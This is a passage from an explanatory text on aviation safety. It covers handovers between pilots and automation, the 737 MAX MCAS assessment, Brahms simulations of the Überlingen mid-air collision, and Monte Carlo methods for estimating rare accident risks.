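- Confirmation: the first agent lets go, and both can see that the exchange has happened.
- Fallback: if no acceptance arrives by a set deadline, a defined action follows that does not depend on the missing agent.

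The first agent keeps control until the second accepts it, so both may briefly have control, but there is no gap when neither does. An autopilot that disconnects on its own gives up control before anyone has accepted it. This is sometimes unavoidable, as when its sensors fail, but designers should count every such disconnection as a handover without an offer.

The deadline has to leave time for the fallback to work. Tabassum and Bai (2021), in *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control for Unmanned Aircraft*, calculated such deadlines for an uncrewed aircraft whose remote pilot is on a slow link. The signal's round trip can take 0.2 to 10 seconds, and another aircraft may be approaching. Their program calculates in advance how long the aircraft can safely wait for the pilot, for each combination of relative position, speed and heading. At every step it compares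 evading at once with the risk of waiting, given the ways the other aircraft might turn or change speed or height. If a command arrives in time, the software looks for a safe manoeuvre close to what the pilot intended. Otherwise, the onboard system avoids the other aircraft on its own.

In 10,000 simulated encounters, waiting for the pilot caused no near collisions. The aircraft used the pilot's commands about 16% more than with the onboard system alone, and it followed the pilot's preferred approach in 84% of cases. The researchers chose the probabilities that determined how the other aircraft moved, so the reliability of the deadlines depends on how accurate those probabilities are. The scheme also depends on automation that can finish the task if the pilot never answers, whereas on the Boeing 737 MAX the crew was the fallback for the automation.

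### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is a version of the 737 with larger engines. Boeing found that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It made aerodynamic changes and added an automatic function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer at the tail. Two aircraft crashed within five months of each other after MCAS activated on false readings. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, examines how Boeing had assessed MCAS.

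MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It moved the stabilizer when the angle-of-attack reading from a single sensor exceeded a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

Boeing gave MCAS more authority during development. It first designed the function for medium Mach numbers (speeds relative to the speed of sound) and later extended it to low ones. A stabilizer has less effect at low speed and has to move further, so Boeing raised the limit on a single movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. This did not limit the total movement, because MCAS could act again after each correction by the pilot. Pilots reassessed the hazards in a simulator after the change, and Boeing kept its original hazard classification.

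That classification was "major" for normal flight, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". It meant that an unwanted activation should be rare and might add to the crew's work or make the aircraft harder to control. The classification matters because it determines how strict the requirements for the equipment, procedures and training will be. It rested on these assumptions about the pilots:

- They would readily recognise the movement from the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier controls.
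- They would immediately trim the aircraft to remove the extra force.
- If the movement continued, they would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which ends with switching off the electric trim and trimming by hand.

These were Boeing's usual assumptions, and FAA guidance allowed them. To test the hazard, Boeing moved the stabilizer in a simulator as MCAS would. It wanted to know how pilots would respond to the movement whatever the cause, so it did not simulate a false angle-of-attack reading. This gave the pilots a fairly clear problem to solve.

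The real crews had to deal with several warnings at once. The false reading that triggered MCAS also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. It also made the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's, which produced two more alerts. Most of these warnings began at take-off, before MCAS had moved the stabilizer.

| Flight | Error in the left sensor | What the crew did | Outcome |
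|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, previous flight of the same aircraft | About 20° | Countered several MCAS movements, then switched off the electric trim. Switched it back on, saw the problem return, and switched it off again. | Flew on with manual trim and landed |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 movements in six minutes with the trim switches, the last few only partly | Crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people |
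| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | About 59° | Partly countered the first movement and fully countered the second, then switched off the electric trim | Crashed near Ejere, killing 157 people |

(The sensor errors are differences from the reading on the right side.)

On the Lion Air accident flight, the crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from acting. MCAS started acting again after they retracted the flaps.

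The Ethiopian crew flipped the switches that Boeing expected pilots to use, but those switches disconnected the pilots' electric trim along with the automation's, removing their easiest way to undo what the automation had done. The aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so the crew had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs by the pilots, which suggests that someone had switched the trim back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. A handover test should therefore check what pilots can still do after switching the automation off, and how much of what it did they will have to reverse.

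The NTSB found that the three crews each responded differently and that none responded as assumed. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect the pilots' response. It noted a similar problem on Air France flight 447, whose crew received a series of failure messages that did not help them identify the blocked airspeed probes.

The previous Lion Air crew's safe landing shows that the procedure could work. But they needed several movements to recognise the problem, whereas the safety assessment assumed immediate action. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said the recommendation report did not analyse the pilots' actions, so it does not show how much better another crew would have done. The criticism of the assessment does not depend on that, because Boeing had not tested the situation that the crews faced.

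The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. The FAA should require Boeing to reassess the MAX, taking into account every alert that might accompany a failure, and to make changes where pilots might not respond as assumed. It should require the same of other manufacturers for their airliners, and notify foreign regulators. The NTSB also recommended that the FAA develop proper methods for testing assumptions about pilot response, and then require manufacturers to use them. Finally, the FAA should develop standards for displays that tell a crew which action to take first, and then require such displays on aircraft. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already pointed out in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design.

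After the first accident, the FAA issued an emergency directive in which it described the symptoms and instructed crews to use the runaway stabilizer procedure and leave the trim switched off. After the second, it grounded the aircraft with an emergency order of prohibition (FAA, *737 RTS Summary*, 2022). Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and to act only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and Congress changed certification law in 2020.

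A test used to set a time budget for pilots' responses should introduce the underlying fault and let the simulator produce every consequence. When testers moved the stabilizer directly, they measured how quickly pilots could solve a problem already isolated for them. A false sensor reading would also have tested whether pilots could find the problem.

### When to sound the alert

Eraslan and colleagues studied whether the timing of an alert affects how smoothly a pilot takes over. They wanted an alternative to autopilots that disconnect only when they can no longer cope. Their alert depends on how much control the autopilot has left:

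reserve = 1 − |u| / u_max

Here u is the autopilot's command to a control surface and u_max is the surface's limit. The reserve is 1 when the command is zero and 0 when the command reaches that limit. The alert comes when the reserve's rate of change goes far outside its normal range.

Fifteen volunteers, one of them an airline pilot, sat at a desk with a joystick and kept a dot on a moving line. An autopilot did this first. Then a fault abruptly changed how the simulated aircraft responded, and a sound told the volunteer to take over. Each person tried three timings:

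| Alert | Seconds from fault to alert | Seconds from fault to takeover | Tracking error | Jolt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0 | 0.98 | 354 | 82 |
| Based on reserve | 1.1 | 2.12 | 348 | 26 |
| Late | 5.5 | 6.64 | 383 | 216 |

The jolt is the increase in tracking error from the ten seconds before the fault to the ten seconds after it. In a simulation with the autopilot alone, the tracking error was 478. The volunteers had a lower error with every alert timing. The alert based on reserve gave the smoothest transfer, and its tracking error was not significantly different from that of the immediate alert.

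With a milder fault, the jolt was about 200 for all three alert timings. Only three people took part, and the measure was unsuitable because it covered only the ten seconds after the fault. With the late alert, the volunteers took control 11 seconds after the fault, so that score measured the autopilot rather than the handover.

The volunteers also knew that an alert was coming and what to do when they heard it. The experiment is therefore useful evidence on alert timing, but weak evidence on how long an airline crew would take to understand a real failure.

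In a second arrangement, the person never took over. Volunteers watched a simulated F-16's control surfaces lose most of their effectiveness, and moved a lever to set how much accuracy the autopilot should give up to keep some control in reserve. Eraslan and colleagues reported smaller tracking errors and a larger reserve with this kind of cooperation too. They did not compare the two arrangements. Gradual sharing avoids a sudden handover, but the person still has to judge the situation correctly, and the automation has to keep working.

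### Limits that drift with the automation

Another form of gradual sharing adds the pilot's command to the automation's:

total command = pilot's command + automation's command

Software adjusts how much the automation may contribute, often according to the pilot's workload or how well the pilot and automation agree. Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, identify a flaw in this approach. The automation affects how the aircraft behaves, which affects the pilot's workload. If the software uses that workload to limit the automation, faulty automation can shift its own limits.

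They define workload as

w = y² + (dy/dt)²

where y is the pilot's command, so both large and rapid movements count. The software keeps w within a band, because too much work overloads a pilot and too little can make the pilot lose track of the situation. The band has to move during the flight, since some manoeuvres take more work than others. In the method that Uzun and Yildiz had published a year earlier, the software calculated the band from the aircraft's actual state. When they simulated an automation command that grew steadily more wrong, the aircraft's path changed, the band moved with it, and the software continued to accept the bad command.

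MCAS had a simpler version of this weakness. Each new movement started from wherever the earlier movements and the pilots' corrections had left the stabilizer, so a limit on each movement did not stop the total from growing.

The remedy is to calculate the limits from a path that the automation cannot influence. When the automation engages, the software starts a second simulation of the aircraft and pilot with no assistance, and sets the workload band from that. A further limit keeps the real aircraft close to this pilot-only path. At each moment, the software considers the commands that satisfy all the limits and allows the one closest to what the automation requested. Zero assistance always satisfies the limits, so the software always has a permitted command.

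Uzun and Yildiz tested the method on a simulated F-16 whose pilot was trying to follow a changing pitch angle. The table gives the change in tracking error compared with the pilot flying alone:

| Automation | No limits | Limits from the pilot-only path |
|---|---|---|
| Working properly | −30.2% | −12.9% |
| Command drifts | +13.8% | +0.9% |
| Command freezes | +7.5% | −0.5% |
| Command reversed | +61.9% | +11.1% |
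| Command 35 times too strong | +76.7% | −13.3% |

The limits contain all four faults, but they remove more than half the benefit of automation that works. Most of the table compares the new method with no limits. Uzun and Yildiz compared it with their earlier method only for the drifting command, where the new limits stayed in place and the old ones did not.

These simulations used an equation with fixed settings in place of a human pilot, and the proof assumes that this simulated pilot can keep the aircraft stable without help. Damage to the aircraft could make the pilot-only path wrong, as could a startled or exhausted pilot. If the pilot has collapsed, reducing the automation's contribution to zero leaves no one in control of the aircraft.

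## Simulating a whole operation: the Überlingen model

What-if simulation covers a whole operation, including the events that lead up to a handover of control. Analysts build a model of the operation, run it repeatedly with altered staffing, equipment, rules or timing, and compare the outcomes. A test of a single handover starts only when control has to change. In the Überlingen collision, the minutes before that mattered just as much, because a late Airbus, out-of-service telephones and an absent colleague affected when the controller noticed the two aircraft.

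Clancey and colleagues built such a model of the Zurich control room, the three aircraft involved, their crews and TCAS. They wrote it in Brahms, a language from the 1990s for simulating how people work. The model represents normal operations and includes the failures of that night as options, so the accident is one of several situations it can simulate.

### People, places and tools in Brahms

A Brahms model describes work as activities, whereas many other models describe it as functions, such as "determine the altitude". In Brahms, the pilot moves to where the display is visible, perhaps presses a button, and reads the number. Each activity takes time and happens in a particular place. Clancey and colleagues started from the airliner descent in Work Models that Compute and rewrote its functions as activities. Brahms also allows two people with the same job to have different beliefs and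 habits, while every agent in the original model works from the same description of the job.

Brahms separates facts, which are true in the simulated world, from beliefs, which an agent takes to be true. A telephone can be out of order while the controller believes it works. Agents form new beliefs by looking, listening or reasoning, and choose their activities based on what they believe.

Two kinds of rule drive each agent. A thoughtframe derives a new belief from existing ones, and a workframe starts an activity when its conditions hold. With the visual conflict alert out of service, the simulated controller deals with a conflict in four steps:

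1. He looks at a radar display, which gives him beliefs about the flights on it.
2. A thoughtframe checks whether two flights are on crossing paths, less than 25 nautical miles apart and less than 1,500 feet apart in height. If they are, he believes they are in conflict.
3. A workframe has him call one of the aircraft and tell it to climb or descend, depending on the next height in its flight plan. Speaking takes two to four seconds.
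4. He keeps monitoring the pair.

He can do this only while he is at a display and free to look at it. As on the night of the collision, he has two workstations and must move between them. He gives the highest priority to landing aircraft and imminent collisions, then to calls and routine handovers, and the lowest to watching the radar, so he stops watching it when the delayed Airbus takes up his time.

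Some activities have a fixed duration, while for others the program picks a random duration between a minimum and a maximum. Giving an aircraft a new height takes 20 to 30 seconds, and an ordinary handover takes 15 to 20. Each attempt to telephone Friedrichshafen takes 30 seconds, and an assistant needs about three minutes to find another number. Because of this randomness, the same starting conditions can lead to a different sequence of events on each run.

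### Changing the staff, the equipment and the rules

To set up a run, an analyst edits the initial facts and beliefs and leaves the rules alone. The model has six main switches:

- one controller or two
- TCAS on or off
- a Tupolev crew that follows TCAS, or one that follows the controller
- the visual conflict alert working or not
- the late Airbus present or absent
- the telephones working or not

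A crew that follows TCAS ignores a contrary order from the controller, and if it has already begun to obey that order, it reverses course. Six two-way switches give 2⁶ = 64 combinations, but only 48 are distinct, because whether the crew follows TCAS makes no difference when TCAS is off.

Clancey and colleagues tried ten of the 48. They also ran the model with no controller and no TCAS, to confirm that the flight paths really did meet near Überlingen. With two controllers on duty, none of the four tests ended in a collision, even when the alert and the telephones were out and the crew would have followed the controller over TCAS. The tests with one controller had more varied results:

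| TCAS | Tupolev crew follows | Visual alert | Telephones | Collision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | TCAS | Working | Working | No. A traffic advisory sounds, but the controller acts early enough to prevent a resolution advisory. |
| On | TCAS | Working | Out | No. The alert makes up for the distraction of the Airbus. |
| On | TCAS | Out | Working | No. The crew is already following TCAS when the controller orders a descent. |
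| On | TCAS | Out | Out | No, for the same reason. |
| Off | – | Out | Out | Yes. The order to descend comes too late. |
| On | Controller | Out | Out | It depends on when the controller gives the order. |

No test with one controller isolates the effect of the telephones, although Clancey and colleagues write that working telephones predictably prevented the collision. In one of the two tests with working telephones, the alert also worked, and in the other, the crew avoided the collision by obeying TCAS. The late Airbus was present in all ten tests, so they do not show what would have happened without it.

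The fourth row is weak for a different reason: the simulation did not produce the situation it was supposed to test. Clancey and colleagues had thought a collision likely there because a crew already descending might not reverse in time. In the simulation, the controller's order came after the advisory, so the crew had nothing to reverse.

Ladkin argues that the aircraft would have missed each other if the Boeing had not received a TCAS advisory to descend. The simulated collision without TCAS does not rule this out. Clancey and colleagues mention other runs in which the Boeing received no advisory and stayed level, and the controller's order to the Tupolev was enough to prevent a collision. Ladkin's argument can therefore be right about the actual timing, although a later order could have led to a collision even without TCAS.

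Clancey and colleagues did not test the other 38 combinations. They decided there was no point in varying the accident until they had checked that the model reproduced it properly, and that work took up the rest of the project.

### Ten runs of the accident

For the main experiment in *Aviation Safety*, Rungta, Brat and colleagues set the model's switches to match the night of the collision: one controller, a late Airbus, no telephones, no visual alert, and a Tupolev crew that followed the controller's instructions. They describe ten runs of this configuration. A run counts as a collision if the aircraft cross with less than 100 feet between them vertically.

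| Runs | When the controller intervened | What the aircraft did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Before the traffic advisory | The Tupolev descended, so TCAS told the Boeing to climb | No collision |
| 9 | Between the two advisories | The Tupolev started down 5 seconds before the resolution advisory, and the Boeing descended too | Missed by more than 200 feet |
| 5, 8 | Between the two advisories | The Tupolev's crew disconnected the autopilot just as the resolution advisory came, and both aircraft descended | Collision |
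| 4, 7 | Between the two advisories | The Tupolev started down 4 or 5 seconds after the resolution advisory, and both aircraft descended | Missed by just over 100 feet |
| 6, 10 | About 10 seconds after the resolution advisory | The Tupolev had stayed level while the Boeing descended | Missed by more than 600 feet |

An early order was safe because TCAS accounted for the Tupolev's descent and directed the Boeing to climb. A late order was also safe because the Boeing had already descended well below the Tupolev. An order between these times was dangerous because the Tupolev had not descended far enough to affect the advisory and the Boeing was not yet clear.

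A short calculation explains why a few seconds decided the outcome. Both aircraft descended at an average of about 31 feet per second in the real accident, and the model copies those descents. If the Tupolev starts down t seconds earlier or later than the time that would bring the two aircraft to exactly the same height, the gap between them is roughly

31 × t feet

The gap reaches 100 feet when t is about 3.2 seconds, so the orders that cause a collision fall within a period of six or seven seconds. A four-second delay gives 124 feet, which fits the narrow misses in runs 4 and 7. The estimate is rough, since for run 9 it gives 155 feet but the aircraft missed by more than 200.

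Clancey (2014), in *Simulating Cognitive Complexity in Work Systems*, attributes this weakness to TCAS taking no account of what people are saying to each other and deciding. The arrangement is most vulnerable when a controller intervenes a few seconds before a resolution advisory. In two decades of Brahms models, the developers had not seen an outcome depend so heavily on small differences in timing.

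A design change that makes the controller respond slightly sooner could make a collision more likely. In runs 6 and 10, he was very late and the aircraft missed each other comfortably. Had he been ten seconds quicker, he would have given his order at about the time of the advisory, as in runs 5 and 8, which ended in collisions. A new alert is therefore sure to help only if it prompts the controller before the traffic advisory. Otherwise, the design needs another way to stop the two instructions from conflicting.

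The safe result of a late order also depends on an assumption about the crew. In runs 6 and 10, the Tupolev's pilots ignored the TCAS instruction to climb and flew level until the controller called. Rungta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what the real crew would have done if the controller had stayed silent. They think the crew might have climbed, since more than one pilot was interpreting TCAS correctly.

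### What two collisions in ten can show

Ten runs are enough to show the pattern but far too few to estimate how often the model produces a collision. Two collisions in ten runs give a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 56 per cent for the true rate.

Clancey and colleagues had run an earlier version of the model 100 times and counted 19 collisions, which would narrow the range for the collision rate to about 12 to 28 per cent. But in some of those runs the aircraft reached the crossing point at different times and were never on a collision course, and the researchers later changed the model considerably.

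One of those changes probably affects the rate directly. On the night, the controller was also handling other flights. In about ten minutes of the radio transcript, he had 18 conversations averaging 28 seconds each, or 48 seconds of every minute. The modellers did not have time to simulate these flights individually, so they gave the simulated controller a single activity, "handling other flights", that lasted 48 seconds and repeated every minute. This kept him so busy that he rarely noticed the conflict.

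To correct this, they added a shortcut. As soon as the simulated TCAS issues a traffic advisory, the model makes the conflict noticeable at the controller's left-hand workstation. If he is working there, he interrupts what he is doing and intervenes. The real TCAS sent nothing to the controller, but the shortcut rests on the reasonable assumption that anyone working at that screen would notice two aircraft so close together.

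However, the shortcut makes him likely to act just after the traffic advisory, when an order is dangerous. In ten runs of the earlier version, he never intervened between the two advisories. He did so three times in a later set of ten and five times in the final set. Other changes contributed to this increase, but the share of orders that fell in the dangerous interval clearly depended on how the modellers represented his attention.

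### Searching the timings systematically

When the program picks durations at random, an unusual combination may never occur. Rungta and colleagues therefore modified Brahms to work through the combinations in order, using a form of model checking. Wherever an activity can last for different lengths of time, the program picks one and runs the simulation to its end, then goes back and picks another until it has tried them all. Each complete sequence of events is called a trace.

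A model checker often stores every state it visits so that it doesn't examine the same one twice. For this model, each state would have to include every agent's beliefs and current activities, which could take too much memory. The program therefore explores the traces without storing visited states.

Generating one trace took about 15 minutes. The gap between the shortest and longest duration ranged from two seconds for some activities to a few hundred for others, so trying every possible second was impractical. Rungta and colleagues used only the minimum, median and maximum duration of each activity. Even so, the number of traces grows quickly. They do not say how many activities the search varied, but seven would give

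3⁷ = 2,187 traces

and at 15 minutes each, these would take about 23 days on one computer. An eighth activity would raise the time to 68 days. (Several computers could share the work, since no trace depends on another.) Rungta and colleagues estimated that generating every possible trace would take a few weeks, which seems much too low. Two activities that could each last any of 100 whole seconds would already give 10,000 traces and take more than three months.

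About a third of the traces in the search ended in a collision. On the night of the accident, the controller finished with the Airbus a few seconds before the traffic advisory, by telling its crew to contact Friedrichshafen themselves. In all ten random runs, he finished only after the resolution advisory. But the search produced traces in which he finished before the traffic advisory. In some of them he then resolved the conflict, and in others the aircraft still collided.

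Rungta and colleagues conclude that the Airbus could make the controller's situation worse but was not the only cause of the accident. This gives designers a reason not to rely on a fix that only removes the distraction slightly sooner, because the controller would still have to look at the right display, recognise the conflict and reach the crew in time.

### Why a third is not an accident probability

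The search counts every combination of durations once, however likely it is. Two of the three values it uses for each activity are extremes. In the example with seven activities, only one of the 2,187 traces gives every activity its median duration, and it counts the same as the trace in which every activity takes its maximum duration. The fraction of traces with a given outcome would equal the probability of that outcome only if all the combinations were equally likely.

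Rungta and colleagues also deliberately set up the model so that every trace begins with the conditions of the collision already in place. Calculating accident risk would also require knowing how often these conditions occur together, which is extremely rarely.

They suggest assigning probabilities to some of the switches, such as the chance that the telephones are down or that the second controller is on a break. A program called PRISM could then calculate the probability of a collision from the traces. Finding realistic figures would be harder than doing the calculation.

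The search is also exhaustive only for the durations it tries. If an activity can last from 0 to 200 seconds, the search tries 0, 100 and 200. It would miss a collision that occurs only when the activity lasts between 47 and 53 seconds. This matters here because the dangerous period in the ten runs was only about six seconds long.

The search also leaves out mistakes. Agents in this model always learn information correctly. The simulated controller understands every call, even a radio call at his other workstation while he is talking to someone else, whereas the real controller had to ask the Tupolev's crew to repeat their first call. Rungta and colleagues planned to add human and equipment errors later, which would further increase the number of traces.

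### Checking the model against the night itself

Modellers usually validate a simulation by comparing it with events they did not use to build it. Clancey and colleagues had little other data to compare this model with, because most of their detailed information came from the accident they were trying to reproduce.

The clearest example is the emergency descents, in which the simulated aircraft follow the recorded paths of the real ones. If the Tupolev's descent and the resolution advisory coincide as they did on the night, the aircraft are bound to collide. Runs 5 and 8 therefore do not independently confirm that the model predicts how crews and aircraft behave. The model does generate the time of the controller's order, so that is the result worth comparing with the record.

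The simulated controller gives the order once two aircraft come within a set distance of each other. The researchers first set this distance at 65 nautical miles. The simulated controller then intervened as soon as the Tupolev entered his airspace, with the aircraft 64 miles apart, and they did not collide. The real controller had testified that he did not consider the approach critical at that point. German investigators put the last suitable moment for an ordinary instruction at about 20 miles. The researchers settled on 25, which is plausible, but they derived it largely from the behaviour the model was supposed to explain.

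Modellers usually avoid this problem by building a Brahms model from observations of the workplace, but nobody had made such observations in Zurich in 2002. Clancey and colleagues therefore did not know when controllers there typically noticed a conflict, how much they relied on the alert, or what they did without it. The accident record also does not show what the controller was doing for 48 seconds between his third failed telephone call and his last instruction to the Airbus. In the simulation, a single look at the radar during that time would have revealed the conflict.

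The model simplifies the cockpits even more. Each aircraft has one pilot who does all the work, so nobody in the simulated Tupolev can argue for following TCAS. Clancey and colleagues estimated that simulating the cockpit discussions would alone take a year. They used a switch in the model instead, so it can show what happens if a crew obeys the controller, but not why the crew does so.

They also removed some of the model's variation. In early runs, the controller sometimes called the Boeing, or told the Tupolev to climb. The researchers adjusted the flights so that the Tupolev always arrived slightly higher, which made TCAS instruct it to climb. They also had the controller call the more northerly aircraft first, as if he read the screen from top to bottom. These changes made the effect of timing easier to study, but the collision rate does not reflect many of the ways the night could have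 gone differently.

The most revealing mismatch between the simulation and the accident is when the controller finished with the Airbus. The real controller finished with it, moved to his other workstation, and began ordering the Tupolev down about 11 seconds later. In the five simulated runs where the controller intervened between the advisories, he had not yet finished with the Airbus. Runs 5 and 8 therefore ended the same way as the real accident, but through a different sequence of events. The model's rules allow the real sequence, since the systematic search produced it. More likely, the work on the Airbus lasted too long or started too late in the random runs.

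Rungta and colleagues say the discrepancy raises questions about how much variability a model should have. The discrepancy also shows why analysts should compare intermediate events as well as outcomes, because anyone who checked only whether the aircraft collided would have counted runs 5 and 8 as successful reproductions.

These problems cast more doubt on the collision rates than on the finding about timing. In the accident, TCAS did not take the controller's instruction into account, and both aircraft descended at about the same rate. Given those two facts, an order given close in time to the advisory is dangerous however the model represents telephones and workstations. The model offers little evidence about how often a controller would give an order at that moment.

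### Use on designs that do not exist yet

The Überlingen model tested the method on a known accident. *Ensuring Aviation Safety*, Rungta's talk on NASA's combined modelling and analysis, lists three other applications: the Air France 447 accident, a descent profile optimised in advance, and go-arounds, in which a crew breaks off a landing and climbs away. The first is also a past accident, and the other two are manoeuvres that airline crews already fly, so none of them tests whether the method can find a serious fault in a future division of authority.

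The best example of using Brahms to design something new is OCAMS, a system of software agents for space flight operations that predates the Überlingen model. *Workflow Agents vs. Expert Systems* (Clancey et al., 2008) describes the system and compares simulations of current and future operations for a task called mirroring. In the simulations, automation cut the time spent on mirroring from 5 per cent of an eight-hour shift to 0.5 per cent, or from 24 minutes to about two and a half.

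That was easier than modelling a new cockpit or control centre. People were already doing the job, so the modellers could observe them and check the simulation of current operations before changing it. They also wanted to estimate an amount of time, which is less sensitive to small errors than a collision that depends on a few seconds.

A team designing flights with one pilot awake in cruise could observe today's crews, but not the lone pilot the model has to represent. It would have to use simulator trials to estimate many of the model's durations, such as how long a resting pilot takes to wake and understand a problem. It could then vary those durations to see which ones change the outcome, and measure those more carefully before relying on the result.

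## Estimating rare accidents with large numbers of simulated encounters

Estimating how often a controller's order would clash with a TCAS advisory, as in the Überlingen model, requires Monte Carlo simulation, which uses far more than ten runs and makes random choices that follow realistic probabilities. On each run, the program draws a value for each uncertain quantity, such as the altimeter's error or the pilot's delay, and simulates the encounter to its end. The share of runs that end in a collision is the estimated probability of a collision.

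That probability applies only to the kind of encounter simulated. The rate per flight hour is

accidents per hour = encounters per hour × P(accident | encounter)

Analysts can take the encounter rate for existing traffic from radar records, but for traffic that does not exist yet, they have to assume the rate or simulate it too.

### How many runs are enough

If an accident has probability p on each run, the chance of seeing none in N independent runs is (1 − p)ᴺ. The largest p that would still produce a clean record at least 5 per cent of the time satisfies

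(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/N

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 3,000 runs without an accident, an analyst can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the probability is below about one in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in a billion would take three billion clean runs.

If accidents do occur in the simulation, the precision of the estimate depends on how many there are. A count of n has a standard error of about √n, which is 10 per cent of the count for 100 accidents and 50 per cent for four. Both rules account only for random sampling error. If the simulated pilots never misread a display, three billion runs will not show what happens when a real pilot misreads one.

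### Slow pilots and missed alerts

*Impact of Pilot Delay and Non-Responsiveness on the Safety Performance*, by Consiglio, Hoadley and colleagues, describes a NASA experiment from about 2008. The experiment simulated crews who used a cockpit program to keep their own aircraft apart from others. The program looked ten minutes ahead for conflicts, in which two aircraft were predicted to come closer than the required distance of about five nautical miles. When it found one, the pilot had to ask for a new route, review it and accept it.

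The researchers varied the average delay before the pilot reacted from 3.5 seconds (which their summary rounds to five) to 240 seconds. They also had pilots ignore up to 10 per cent of alerts. In 85 runs, they collected 6,978.5 flight hours and 24,384 conflicts, at roughly 5, 8 and 12 times the average density of a typical US sector. With every pilot responding, these were the losses of separation:

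| Average delay | 5 times typical density | 8 times | 12 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 s | 0 of 583 conflicts | 1 of 316 | 2 of 2,307 |
| 46 s | 0 of 150 | 1 of 289 | 1 of 484 |
| 90 s | 0 of 744 | 1 of 284 | 7 of 2,463 |
| 240 s | 1 of 142 | 2 of 296 | 10 of 514 |

Consiglio and colleagues concluded that the system could tolerate delays of 90 seconds or more, depending on the traffic. Finding no losses of separation in 744 conflicts supports only an upper bound of 3/744, or about 0.4 per cent, on the loss rate. In the densest traffic, the rise from two losses to seven could easily be due to chance. The effect of a 240-second delay is clear, however, because the loss rate was more than 20 times the rate with a 3.5-second delay.

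The alert times explain why. To stop both crews from turning at once, the program alerted the crew with right of way three minutes after the other. If that crew then took four minutes to react, only three of the original ten minutes remained, and the program had fewer routes to choose from.

Missed alerts did more damage than moderate delays. If each pilot ignores one alert in ten, both will ignore the same conflict about 1 per cent of the time, and a loss of separation is then certain. In the densest traffic, the actual loss rate was 2 per cent, against 0.6 per cent when everyone responded. (These figures combine all the delays. They also include 37 losses with everyone responding, where the paper's breakdown by delay has only 20 for nearly the same number of conflicts.)

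The experiment had no short-term backup system, and aircraft could not climb or descend to avoid each other, so a complete system should lose separation less often. However, wind forecasts and data links were perfect, and errors in either could make losses more frequent. Losses of separation also rarely lead to collisions, and 24,384 conflicts are far too few to estimate how often they do.

### Splitting the path to an accident

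Rare-event methods reduce the number of runs by estimating one stage of the path to an accident at a time. Suppose a ground system keeps aircraft apart, with TCAS and the pilots' eyesight as backups, and the figures are as follows:

- In one conflict in 10,000, the ground system cannot locate one of the aircraft.
- In one in five of those cases, TCAS fails too, because it uses the same transponder.
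- In three in ten of what remains, the pilots do not see each other in time.

The probability of a near collision by this path is

10⁻⁴ × 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 × 10⁻⁶

Plain simulation would need about 17 million runs to produce 100 such cases. When the simulation is split into stages, a million runs produce about 100 conflicts with an aircraft that cannot be located. The program saves these conflicts and starts a few thousand short runs of each later stage from them.

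These layers are not independent, so each later probability has to be conditional on the earlier failures. Using an overall TCAS failure rate of, say, one in 100 would make the estimate 20 times too low.

Thipphavong applied this method to a NASA design with the same kinds of backup in *Accelerated Monte Carlo Simulation for Safety Analysis of the Advanced Airspace Concept*, around 2010. Ten billion plain runs took 15.7 hours and produced 262 near collisions. The staged method took 39 minutes and gave an estimate equivalent to 291, a difference small enough to be chance. About 93 per cent of the estimated risk came from cases where the ground system could not locate an aircraft.

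When a path to a collision has no obvious list of failures, the program can define stages by how close the two aircraft get. It saves the runs in which they come within, say, six miles, copies them, and continues each copy with new random draws to see what share come within five. If there are five stages and one run in 20 passes each, the overall probability is 0.05⁵, or about three in ten million.

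### Moving authority from the cockpit to the ground

European researchers used this kind of staging to study whether crews could keep their own aircraft safely apart from others in very dense traffic. An early design for flights over the Mediterranean had failed because, in heavy traffic, its avoidance manoeuvres created almost as many conflicts as they solved. Its successor, A3, had two layers. The planning layer used priority rules to remove conflicts about ten minutes ahead, and the short-term layer required every aircraft involved in a conflict to turn.

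*Final Report on Accident Risk Assessment of the A3 operation* (Blom and Bakker, 2011) tested A3 with a model of pilots, navigation, data links and cockpit software that had 164 adjustable parameters. The simulated traffic was three times as dense as in the busiest European airspace of 2005. No two aircraft came within two miles of each other, even with staging.

That did not mean the risk was zero. Distance stages often miss sudden equipment failures because the runs that pass the first stage rarely contain one. Blom and Bakker therefore ran the model with the shared radio frequency for position reports already out of service, and multiplied the results by the assumed one-in-a-million chance of that failure. The estimated collision risk was about five times the target they had derived. They suggested making the failure one-fifth as likely or relying on a better collision-avoidance system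 as backup.

Researchers then moved authority to the ground by giving A3's two layers to a ground system, with a planning controller and a tactical controller approving its proposals. This version performed far worse. An independent team used the simulation results to redesign it, and Blom and Bakker (2017) tested the new version in *Emergent Behaviour of Trajectory Based Operations Under Very High En-route Traffic Demand*.

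The redesign made eight changes. For example, the computer now worked through all the knock-on conflicts before involving anyone, and it sent the most urgent instructions first. Short-term instructions went straight to the crew, so the tactical controller no longer approved them.

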